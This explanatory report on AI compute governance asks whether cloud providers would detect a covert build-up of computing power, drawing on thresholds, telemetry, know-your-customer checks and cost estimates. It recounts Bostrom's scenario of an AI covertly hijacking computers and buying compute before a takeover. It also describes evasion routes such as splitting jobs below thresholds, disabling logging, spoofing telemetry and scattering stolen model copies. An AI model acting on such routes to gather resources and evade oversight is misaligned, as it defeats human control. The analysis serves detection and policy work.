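# Would cloud computing reveal a covert build-up of computing power? How detectable secret large-scale computation is

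## What covert accumulation of computing power means

Covert accumulation of computing power is the gathering of a large amount of processing capacity by someone who conceals the fact, their identity or the purpose. The subject comes up mostly in AI policy, because the most capable AI systems take an enormous amount of computation to make and run, and anyone who wanted one in secret would have to get that computation done somewhere. Much of the world's supply belongs to cloud providers, which rent out machines in their data centres and identify, bill and measure their customers. The natural assumption that they would notice a covert build-up combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

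### Computing power, training and inference

Computing power, or compute, can mean the capacity of chips or the total work they do. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Speed is FLOP per second, and the size of a job is a total:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

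Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak for thirty days perform about 10^24 FLOP. A hundred would reach the same total in three hundred days, so a rule based on total computation and a rule based on speed would cover different people.

Chips differ in performance, so analysts often convert a mixed stock of hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would perform as much computation. US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of enforcement in international AI agreements, mentions total FLOP, FLOP per second and TPP as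 possible units for a compute threshold, the level above which a violation becomes possible. Crossing a reporting threshold, by contrast, only requires someone to inform an authority.

Capability depends on the compute used in training. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, and during training, software repeatedly feeds it data, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers. A bigger model needs more operations per step and more data means more steps, but both have tended to make models better. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expect new capabilities to emerge first in models that need large amounts of compute, as they write in *Governing Through the Cloud*, an analysis of cloud companies as intermediaries for AI rules. Over time, better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a compute threshold that fits one year may be too high a few years later.

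Inference is the running of a finished model, such as to answer questions. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training does, but a large service handles many requests, and its compute use depends on how many copies of the model are running and how fast. Training and inference also look different from outside. Heim and colleagues describe large-scale training as keeping its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among the machines and little to or from the internet. Inference tends to rise and fall with demand, and an operator can often spread independent copies of a model across many sites. Someone who steals a finished model can run it without doing the original training.

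### How renting works

A customer opens an account, gives a name and a payment method, and chooses either a single computer (a node, which may hold several AI chips) or a cluster of linked nodes. The provider supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network, while the customer controls the software. The provider bills for on-demand machines by the second or hour, and for reserved ones by the day or month. The job the customer runs is called a workload.

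Providers do not ordinarily read a workload's code or data. With confidential computing they cannot, because the hardware keeps both unreadable even to the provider. Providers do hold telemetry, the routine measurements of machines such as power draw, temperature, memory use and network traffic. They may try to use it for workload classification, which means inferring what kind of job is running without looking at its content. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term borrowed from banking, instead cover who the customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the service for.

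### Who might do it, and by what route

Covert actors differ in what they need to hide. A developer avoiding rules is usually a real company with real contracts, so it hides the size or nature of a training run rather than its name, for example by presenting one large run as several small ones. It may not rent from an independent provider. Some leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to a provider, and Heim and colleagues warn that such arrangements create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

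A sanctioned firm or state may have an ordinary workload, but the law bars it from buying the computing power, so it needs a front company, a reseller or a friendly jurisdiction. A thief or insider uses somebody else's capacity and hopes that nobody notices the use. An AI system acting on its own starts without a legal identity or a bank account, so it would have to borrow a person's credentials, take over machines, or earn or steal the money to rent some.

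These actors have four routes open to them.

| Route | What the covert actor has to hide | Who is likely to hold the first trace |
|---|---|---|
| Renting from a cloud provider | Identity, purpose or combined size | The provider |
| Hijacking machines or accounts that someone else pays for | The use itself | The account holder or the provider |
| Owning hidden hardware | The purchase, the building and its power supply | Chip sellers, electricity companies, intelligence services |
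| Misusing declared hardware | What the machines are doing | Inspectors, or whoever meters the facility |

Cloud providers have an obvious role in only the first two rows. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem by hardware instead. They ask how to keep monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keep new chips from escaping supervision, and find capacity that is already hidden. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden capacity fails first, because small facilities resemble ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that they review, only two include KYC checks by compute providers.

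### Where the worry comes from

The best-known account of an AI secretly accumulating computing power is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). His takeover scenario has four phases: people build an early AI that can improve itself; the AI becomes the main force in its own improvement; it hides its abilities from its makers during a "covert preparation phase"; and finally it acts in the open. During covert preparation, the AI might expand its hardware by spreading over the internet and hijacking computers. It might also turn to "licit or illicit economic activity to obtain funds with which to buy computer power". Bostrom expects such behaviour because more resources help with almost any final goal, so very different AI systems would have reason to acquire them.

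The scenario does not settle whether anyone would notice. By the third phase the AI is already strongly superintelligent, and Bostrom stipulates that it adopts no plan so stupid that present-day humans could foresee its failure. That comes close to assuming successful concealment. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, relays an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. His doubt is relevant to computing power because even a very intelligent system needs somebody to approve its account and pay its invoices. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* presents a later, slower variant, in which an AI that does not age could favour a restrained, covert approach. If so, its growth might be slow enough to pass for ordinary business.

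Bostrom also considered secret projects run by people. He thought AI research would be harder to monitor than attempts to copy a human brain in software, because AI research "requires only a personal computer", and he suggested that an ordinary software project could serve as a front. A decade later, Heim and colleagues described frontier models trained on thousands to tens of thousands of specialised chips, and treated those chips as something an authority can detect, withhold and count. The hope of detecting a secret project through its computing power depends on this growth in the hardware that AI development needs.

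### The argument that the cloud would reveal it

Heim and colleagues provide most of the premises for an optimistic argument that cloud computing would reveal a covert build-up of computing power. They propose what providers could do, but do not claim that providers already catch covert actors.

1. Computation on the scale that matters needs rented machines.
2. The provider sees the usage.
3. The provider can tell what the usage is for.
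4. The provider knows who is behind it.
5. Someone adds up the pieces when the work spans several accounts or companies.
6. Someone acts on the result in time.

Conclusion: a covert build-up would come to light before it gave its owner much advantage.

If premise 1 is false, the other five don't matter, even if they are all true. To test it, we can use the size and price of AI projects to estimate who could buy the hardware outright, and remote observation of data centres to judge whether the purchase would stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. They infer that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Some of the untraced chips could be held covertly, but others belong to smaller, known companies.

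Premise 2 looks the safest when the machines are rented, because providers must count machine-hours to bill for them. Heim and colleagues rate billing records as very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. The evidence for this premise comes from providers' records and contracts. Hijacking is a harder case because the usage appears under an innocent customer's name, and only reports of real incidents can show who notices it and how.

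Premise 3 is much more open to dispute. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged it likely feasible to recognise large-scale training and inference. They cited classifiers that told apart AI workloads of ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but cautioned that even a 5% error rate might be prohibitive in practice. For example, if a provider hosts 10,000 large jobs, ten of them covert, and its detector wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones, investigators face about 500 false alarms for at most ten real cases. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both the classification and the verification of workloads as unsolved problems.

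Laboratory work has since narrowed the gap. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, using simulated readings of a whole facility's electricity use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is related research. The results most relevant to a covert actor are those in which the operator tries to disguise the job.

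On premise 4, Heim and colleagues concede that customers can fake much of the identifying information they provide. They suggest borrowing the enhanced checks that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning reports on a company's ultimate owners. How well banks have detected front companies is therefore relevant, as are tests of whether AI agents can pass sign-up checks.

Premise 5 has a precedent in a financial crime called structuring, in which someone splits one large activity into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold. Banks look for it through transaction monitoring, which means searching payment records for patterns that suggest concealment. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) draws the parallel and argues that financial and procurement intelligence suits the problem well, since even a scattered training project needs a great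 deal of hardware, along with buildings and staff. The argument is persuasive for purchases, but a customer who rents small amounts from several companies leaves no hardware order to find, and each company has records of only its own share. For this reason, Heim and colleagues see a need for standardised, aggregated reporting across providers. Evidence on premise 5 has to come from models of split workloads and from the experience of banks, whose reports do reach a common authority.

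The engineering part of premise 6 is easy, since providers already cut off accounts. Whether anyone orders a cutoff before the work is finished depends on legal powers, staffing and how long the job lasts. A training run of several months leaves time for an inquiry, but a short burst of inference on a stolen model may not. Incident timelines, from first use to discovery, are the most direct evidence on this question.

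Six independent premises, each 90% likely, would all hold only 53% of the time. This illustrative figure would be too pessimistic as an estimate of detection, because detection does not always require every step to succeed. A provider that recognises a sanctioned firm can refuse it without knowing what it wants to compute. If a well-known developer runs an undeclared training job, no one has to uncover the developer's identity. An employee who discloses the work can make the whole sequence of steps unnecessary.

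### What a detector can learn

People use "detection" to mean at least four things: finding out that the machines exist, who uses them, what they do, and whether their total computing power exceeds a threshold. Most methods establish one or two of these. A satellite image may show that a data centre exists without identifying its tenants. KYC checks link an account to a name. A power meter like those Kimpson and colleagues studied could indicate that training is under way even if the operator discloses nothing, but it would not show whose model is being trained.

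Even location and ownership come apart. Epoch AI's owner figures cover about 78% of frontier AI chips, yet the facilities it has identified house only 15% of them, as Koopmanschap and Barten report. (Epoch AI concentrated on large, visible sites, so a fuller search would find more.)

No single machine shows a customer's total computation, so the provider has to estimate it, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest method multiplies the speed of the rented hardware by the rental time and an assumed rate of use. The result is a rough ceiling on what the customer could have computed with that provider. The provider cannot tell from this ceiling whether the customer ran one large job or twenty small ones. The ceiling also excludes work done elsewhere, so a customer could train a model partway with one company, finish with another, and stay below the threshold at both. Heim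 and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate speed as well as the total, since a cluster fast enough to cross the threshold within a normal training period deserves attention even if the customer leaves early. A patient customer could respond by renting a smaller cluster for longer.

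## How much computing power is needed and what traces it leaves

Whether a covert actor has to rent machines, and whether a provider would find the rental odd, depends on the size of the job. Training runs vary widely in size, so the calculation below uses three totals, each a tenth of the one before. The largest, 10^26 FLOP, is the threshold for California's law on frontier AI models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be far behind the frontier today, but that is still about three times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

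### Chips, megawatts and dollars

An H100 working at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the largest run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A hundred days contain 2,400 hours, and finishing in that time takes about 29,000 chips.

A reasonable estimate of electricity use is 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling. The chip itself draws up to 0.7 kW, and its share of the rest of the server brings the total to nearly 1.3 kW at full load. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the power capacity that the computing equipment needs, and that data centres on average consume 60–80% of their capacity. A busy cluster of 29,000 H100s would therefore draw about 40 MW and need a grid connection of perhaps 44 to 55 MW.

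An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 and close to $3 by August, according to the Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 in an index of completed rentals from specialised GPU clouds and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. The two series use different data, so the gap between them is not simply a discount on advertised rates.

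| Training run | Chip-hours | H100s for 100 days | Power | Rent at $2 | Rent at $2.74 | Rent at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 29,000 | 40 MW | $139 million | $190 million | $245 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 2,900 | 4 MW | $14 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | 290 | 0.4 MW | $1.4 million | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |

The dollar columns are the least reliable. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that H100 rental prices rose 63% in a month on one price index. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* cites an asking price of around $5 per GPU-hour for a large cluster of H200s with delivery in early 2027. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so at that price the largest run would cost nearly $350 million.

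The chip counts are sturdier, though they also rest on assumptions. If the operator achieves 50% of peak instead of 40%, 23,000 chips are enough; at 30% it needs 39,000. Training in a shorter number format can roughly double a chip's speed, which in the best case halves the count. On the other side, the table covers one successful run. A team that has never trained a large model will waste computation on experiments and failed attempts, and if these use as much again as the final run, every figure for chip-hours and rent doubles. (The experiments are mostly small jobs, so they add more to the bill than to the size of the largest cluster.)

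Spread over 300 days, the 10^26 run needs fewer than 10,000 chips and about 13 MW. At a constant price, the total cost stays the same, but the monthly bill falls by two thirds.

### The US licensing threshold in the same units

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued a rule on remote access to AI chips by companies from China and other listed countries. It requires a licence above 12 million TPP. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, that capacity may sit in one data centre or in several linked ones. With about 15,800 TPP per chip, the conversion is short:

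12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750 chips, which roughly matches 95 servers of eight chips each, drawing about 1 MW. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule calls access above this level a "significant volume of computing power".

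A cluster at the threshold performs about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak. It would reach 10^25 in a little over a year and 10^26 in more than ten years, by which time the hardware would be obsolete. A foreign company that wanted to finish a 10^26 run in 100 days would have to exceed the threshold 38 times over or divide the work among dozens of separate arrangements, which would create technical difficulties. The threshold is therefore low enough, by a wide margin, to cover frontier training by a single customer.

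The margin is much thinner for smaller runs. TPP measures capacity, so a customer just below the threshold can keep its machines indefinitely without crossing it. A 10^24 run needs less than half the chips the limit allows.

### Conspicuous to whom

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million, but the estimate assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has since reached 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's newest count. The table below compares each cluster with the worldwide total in operation and with Colossus 2. It also gives a purchase price, assuming $35,000 per chip, including the chip's share of its server and network.

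| Cluster | What it could do in 100 days | Share of Colossus 2 | Share of world capacity, end of 2025 | Cost to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 H100s | 10^26 FLOP | 2% | 1 part in 550 | $1 billion |
| 2,900 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 0.2% | 1 part in 5,500 | $100 million |
| 760 H100s | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.05% | 1 part in 21,000 | $27 million |
| 290 H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 0.02% | 1 part in 55,000 | $10 million |

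Even the largest of these clusters is tiny compared with the world's computing power. If all of Colossus 2 ran one job at 40% of peak, it would finish 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The clusters' small relative size matters most for a developer that already has a large declared fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates OpenAI's capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so an undeclared 10^26 FLOP run lasting 100 days would take less than 2% of it. The electricity company and the chip seller would have no reason to notice, since the purchase and the building are already public.

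An outsider renting the same 29,000 chips, by contrast, has to negotiate with the provider, sign a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars and probably reserve the machines months ahead, so some of the provider's senior staff will know about it. People outside the company may hear too. Sen reports that Anthropic was declining to renew a lease of about 50,000 H200s, less than twice the size of the cluster in the example, and this made the news, partly because the tenant was Anthropic. An obscure front company would attract less press, but the provider ought to question why such a company was spending $190 million on AI chips.

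Whether the provider asks those questions depends partly on its incentives, and the same report describes SpaceX as under pressure to fill short-term leases. The provider's size also matters. The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Divided evenly, that would be over 2 million H100-equivalents each, and 29,000 chips would be little more than 1% of one company's stock. A customer using 2,900 chips would be the most important account at a specialised cloud with 10,000.

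A computation of 10^25 FLOP would be less conspicuous. It would cost $19–25 million, which is a large bill, but many AI start-ups raise more than that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google and Meta used a good part of the rest themselves, but the remainder is enough for a great many mid-sized customers whose work the public knows little about. Providers do not publish how many clients they have at each size, so it is impossible to say exactly how small a customer must be to have many others like it. A customer using 290 chips, or 36 servers, with a plausible name and a valid payment method would almost certainly be small enough.

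If a thief ran those 290 chips on somebody else's account, the victim's bill would grow by about $19,000 a day at the October transaction price. That sum is unremarkable to a provider but could alarm the account holder.

The first premise of the optimistic argument, that computation on the scale that matters needs rented machines, is plainly false at 10^24 FLOP, because a medium-sized company could spend $10 million on chips and run them on less than half a megawatt. At 10^26 FLOP, the purchase costs a billion dollars, which only states, very large firms and the best-funded developers could afford. Renting for 100 days costs less than a fifth of the purchase price, so someone with a single job to run has a strong reason to prefer the cloud, though someone with years of work has much less. The rise in rents for older chips also favours buying, since owners can expect their hardware to keep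 more of its value.

A hidden owner must also find the electricity. Forty megawatts is near the bottom of the range in Epoch AI's survey of sites, which runs from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. *AI data centers*, which reports the survey, says it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Newer chips need less power for the same computation. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of equipment power, or about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with nearly 1.3 kW per chip in a server of actual H100s. On hardware like Colossus 2's, the 10^26 run would draw roughly 30 to 37 MW with cooling.

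### Strength from running a finished model

Someone who steals a finished model, or downloads one its developer has released, needs only enough hardware to run it, and a modest cluster can do a lot of work with it.

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely disclose how large their models are. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), each stored in one byte, and uses 40 billion of them to produce each token, or word fragment. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, is similar. The parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so sixteen of them, in two ordinary servers, can hold one copy of the model with some space left for the text it is processing.

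The speed follows from a rule of thumb that each token costs about two operations per parameter used, or 8 × 10^10 FLOP here. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory, so assume they achieve only 10% of peak:

16 chips × 10^14 FLOP per second ÷ (8 × 10^10 FLOP per token) = 20,000 tokens per second

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers generated about 14,800 tokens per second from a model of similar design. That is 1,850 per chip, somewhat more than the 1,250 assumed here. At 50 tokens per second each, which is several times faster than most people read, one copy of the model could carry on 400 conversations at once or direct 400 agents on separate tasks.

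| Cluster | Copies of the model in memory | Simultaneous conversations or agents |
|---|---|---|
| 290 H100s | 18 | 7,000 |
| 760 H100s | 47 | 19,000 |
| 2,900 H100s | 180 | 72,000 |
| 29,000 H100s | 1,800 | 720,000 |

These are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Agents that keep long documents in context use up spare memory, which could reduce the figures in the last column severalfold. A larger model would reduce both the spare memory and those figures. The output of 19,000 agents also isn't equivalent to that of 19,000 skilled workers, because it depends on how good the model is and whether the agents can usefully divide the work. Still, a cluster at the US licensing threshold would need over ten years to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but it could run thousands of agents on someone else's model as soon as it received the model files.

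The trace is also much easier to split up, because the copies can run in different places. Each copy needs two servers, which draw about 22 kW and rent for about $32,000 a month at the October transaction price. A small company with one AI product might spend that much. Forty-seven such rentals, each in a different place, would add up to the threshold cluster without any one of them looking unusual. The text going in and out also creates little traffic, since 20,000 tokens per second is less than a tenth of a megabyte per second. The largest transfer is copying the model to a new site, which takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

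Inference is more exposed than training in one respect. An operator can release the machines when a training run ends, but an operator who depends on running copies of a model has to keep paying for them, and every month gives a provider or a creditor another chance to look into the account. Modern training also includes inference. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the results. Those attempts are inference, and the developer can run them on loosely connected machines.

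TPP is a poor measure of this kind of strength because it counts arithmetic and ignores memory. A server of eight H200s holds over 1,100 gigabytes, enough for a copy of the trillion-parameter model. The threshold therefore permits about 95 copies on H200s and 47 on H100s, although the two chips have the same TPP. Another US rule, issued in January for chip exports to China, sets separate limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory (Federal Register, 2026).

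### The same capability with fewer chips each year

The training figures so far each describe a fixed amount of computation. But a covert actor wants a capability, and reaching a given capability takes less computation as methods improve.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. This uncertainty compounds over time. If 29,000 H100s can complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, the number of chips needed to match the same model would fall as follows.

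| Time elapsed | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5,500 | 10,200 | 16,000 |
| 2 years | 1,000 | 3,600 | 8,800 |
| 3 years | 200 | 1,300 | 4,900 |

The central estimate is that in about three and a half years, a cluster at the US threshold could do within 100 days what takes 10^26 FLOP today. The interval runs from just over two years to about six. If a regulator set a threshold in TPP or total FLOP and never updated it, how long it would remain meaningful is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three.

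The interval does not capture all the disagreement among experts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed every six months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main innovations of the past decade at small scale and found that they explained only a minor part of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute, above all the transformer, the design behind current language models. If this is right, the table exaggerates how fast a project with a few hundred chips would catch up. Leading developers also keep many of their improvements secret, so an outsider may learn of them late.

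The share of the world's AI computing capacity needed for a fixed capability falls both because the required cluster shrinks and because total capacity grows. Total capacity has increased 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. If that pace held through 2026, about 53 million H100-equivalents would be in operation at the end of the year. A capability that needed 1/550 of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 would then need about 1/5,000.

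An actor who waits for better methods to reduce the computation needed will fall behind, because everyone else gains from the same methods and most of them have more chips. After a three-year wait, the covert project would have a capability that others had reached three years earlier. An old model gives little commercial advantage, but one that could help someone build a weapon would be just as dangerous after newer models had overtaken it. The cost has also fallen more slowly than the number of chips needed. The central estimate implies that the computation for a fixed capability nearly halved between January and August 2026, but H100 rents rose by about half, so a covert customer's bill would have dropped by only about a fifth.

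## What cloud providers can see of their customers' work

A cloud provider holds the same kinds of record whether a customer rents 290 chips or 29,000. Heim and colleagues sort these records into five levels, from the customer's name to the code the customer runs. They drew on interviews, public documentation and the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, a specialised GPU cloud.

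| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, address, card details, login location, device | Yes | Much of it |
| Hardware and hours | Type and number of chips, network, rental time | Yes, for billing | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by making the job less efficient |
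| Chip use | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, by making the job less efficient |
| Code and data | Program, training data, model settings | No | The provider doesn't see it |

The table describes the situation in early 2024. Current documentation from Google and Amazon is mostly consistent with it, though providers now seem to collect more data about chip use.

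### What the provider holds at each level

When a customer opens an account, the provider asks for names, email addresses, bank or card details, tax numbers and sometimes government identity documents. It also records where and when someone logs in and in which language. A front company may not need to lie on the form, because it can give a real address and bank account without identifying the person in charge. Login records are a little harder to get around, because someone has to disguise the location at every login throughout the project.

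The hardware order is harder to fake because the provider has to deliver it. A customer who wants thousands of chips on one fast network probably intends to train a model, since copies of a finished model need fast links only within small groups of chips. Large orders also tend to involve the provider's staff. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 submission to the US Commerce Department, reported that customers usually had to negotiate for more than 512 AI chips and that providers often designed clusters for a particular customer. That threshold reflected the shortage in 2023 and may be out of date.

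Cloud providers' engineers often stay involved after a customer receives its computing capacity. *Taming the stragglers* (Ahmed and Kumar, 2025) describes how a job run by the AI developer Magic on 8,000 GPUs performed poorly for 40 hours before Google's monitoring service found the slow machines. According to Magic's chief executive, Google's team was available around the clock until the problem was solved. Google knew Magic was training a model without having to infer it from telemetry. A covert customer would have to go without such help or deceive the engineers who provide it.

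Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* lists the power draw and temperature of each GPU, the number of bytes that machines send within and between sections of the cluster, and, on some machine types, traffic through the network switches. Google's dashboards show customers these measurements only for recent machine types in reserved capacity, but Google may well hold more data for its own use. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* describes automatic data collection from both TPUs, which are Google's own AI chips, and their host machines.

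Some of these measurements are much harder to tamper with than others. Google takes some readings from the infrastructure around a customer's machine and others through software inside it (abhijithmp and Ketkar, *GCE GPU monitoring guide*). A customer can't control the sensors outside its machine, but it can remove the software inside or make it report false numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator can spoof the readings from Nvidia's on-chip monitoring or replay old ones.

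This distinction matters most in practice for chip use. Google reports how many seconds each GPU has been busy, and both Google and CoreWeave can log how GPUs communicate during a job, in order to find machines that slow the others down. In training, the chips repeatedly stop to combine their updates, so a log of these exchanges comes close to describing the training run. However, the customer controls the logging. Google Cloud enables its logging library automatically in some software images and lets customers disable it, and CoreWeave does much the same on its newer clusters. Customers who opt out lose the diagnosis of slow machines, and Ahmed and Kumar say that a single slow machine can cut a job's performance by 60–70%.

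Contracts and system design both restrict providers' access to customers' code and data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its staff have no technical means of reaching customer data on EC2, its service for renting machines. According to AWS, Nitro, the system underneath EC2, offers no way to log in to the host or read the memory of a customer's machine, and staff do maintenance through a small set of logged commands. AWS has written this commitment into its service terms, which Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* quotes. Heim and colleagues describe a looser industry norm, under which providers do not access customer data unless they need it to keep the cluster healthy or the law requires it. These promises cover only content, so a provider can keep them and still count machines and measure their electricity use.

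### Estimating total FLOP from the bill

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit based on compute accounting. The provider estimates the FLOP of each job and compares the customer's total with the chip-hours billed. A job missing from the logs would show up as a gap between the two.

Take a customer that rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days. The bill shows 8.64 million chip-hours, or 3.1 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At 40% of peak, the total is

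3.1 × 10^10 chip-seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is slightly above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The provider knows the number of chip-seconds almost exactly, but the 40% and the number format used for the peak speed are assumptions. Other reasonable assumptions give quite different totals.

| Assumption | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 30% of peak, with the machines idle a fifth of the time | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
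| 40% of peak, no idle time | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% of peak, no idle time | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% of the doubled peak for 8-bit numbers, no idle time | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The highest estimate is about four times the lowest, and the EU threshold lies between them. Half of the peak 8-bit performance is probably hard to reach, but a provider can't rule out 8-bit training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have already trained large models with 8-bit numbers.

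This uncertainty affects the timing of warnings. Heim and Egan suggest that providers track accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. If a provider assumed 40% of the ordinary peak and the customer achieved the speed in the last row of the table, the customer would already be 25% over the threshold when the 50% warning came. Basing the warnings on the highest plausible speed would avoid this, but it would also produce more warnings about customers nowhere near the threshold.

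Heim and colleagues say that a 10^26 FLOP run needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak, but those figures give about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Egan's figures, 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% of peak, do give 10^26.

Better telemetry would narrow the range, though no single measurement is conclusive. Google's count of busy seconds replaces the guess about idle time, but a chip can count as busy while it waits for memory. Power draw rises with activity but not in proportion, so a provider would first have to calibrate the measurement for each type of chip. Performance counters, circuits that count the operations a chip carries out, could reveal both the number format and the total number of operations. Heim and colleagues say that such detailed telemetry on an individual customer is unusual and that a provider would have to describe it clearly in its terms of service.

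The calculation is much more useful for ruling customers out than for incriminating them, because the total doesn't distinguish one large job from many small ones. A customer with 200 H100s could perform at most about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, running at the full 8-bit peak. A provider looking for 10^25 FLOP runs could therefore ignore that customer, unless it also had machines elsewhere or kept renting the chips for most of a year.

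### What narrows the view

Providers usually run a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides a physical computer into virtual ones and sits beneath the customer's operating system. Some customers rent "bare metal", which is the whole machine without this layer. They are responsible for all its software, and Heim and colleagues consider chip-use data difficult to collect in this case. The provider still controls the network and supplies the power. Bare metal does not necessarily hide the chips either, since abhijithmp and Ketkar say their guide also applies to bare-metal machines with supported GPUs. How much visibility a provider loses therefore depends on whether it has built sensors outside the customer's software.

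Confidential computing goes further, because it protects the customer's work even from someone who controls the hypervisor. The work runs in a part of the processor called a trusted execution environment, where the hardware encrypts or walls off the memory so that the provider's administrators cannot read it. Before releasing the key that decrypts its model and data, the customer asks the chip for a signed statement of the software it has loaded and checks the signature. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel.

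AWS uses the term more broadly. It describes confidential computing as always on for Nitro machines, with no changes to the customer's code, because its staff have no route into them. That protection comes from AWS's own design of the system, so the customer relies more on the cloud company than it would with a sealed area built by a chip maker. (AWS also offers tools for customers who want cryptographic evidence of what a machine is running.)

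With either arrangement, the provider cannot read the program, the training data, the model's parameters or the text going in and out. On the H100, the confidential mode also switches off the performance counters, which are the most direct way to measure FLOP, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is processing. The provider still knows how many machines the customer has, when they start and stop, how much electricity they draw, how much data moves among them and out to the internet, and who pays. Heim and colleagues note that a provider can measure power and traffic between machines without privileged access to their software, and encrypting the memory does not prevent this.

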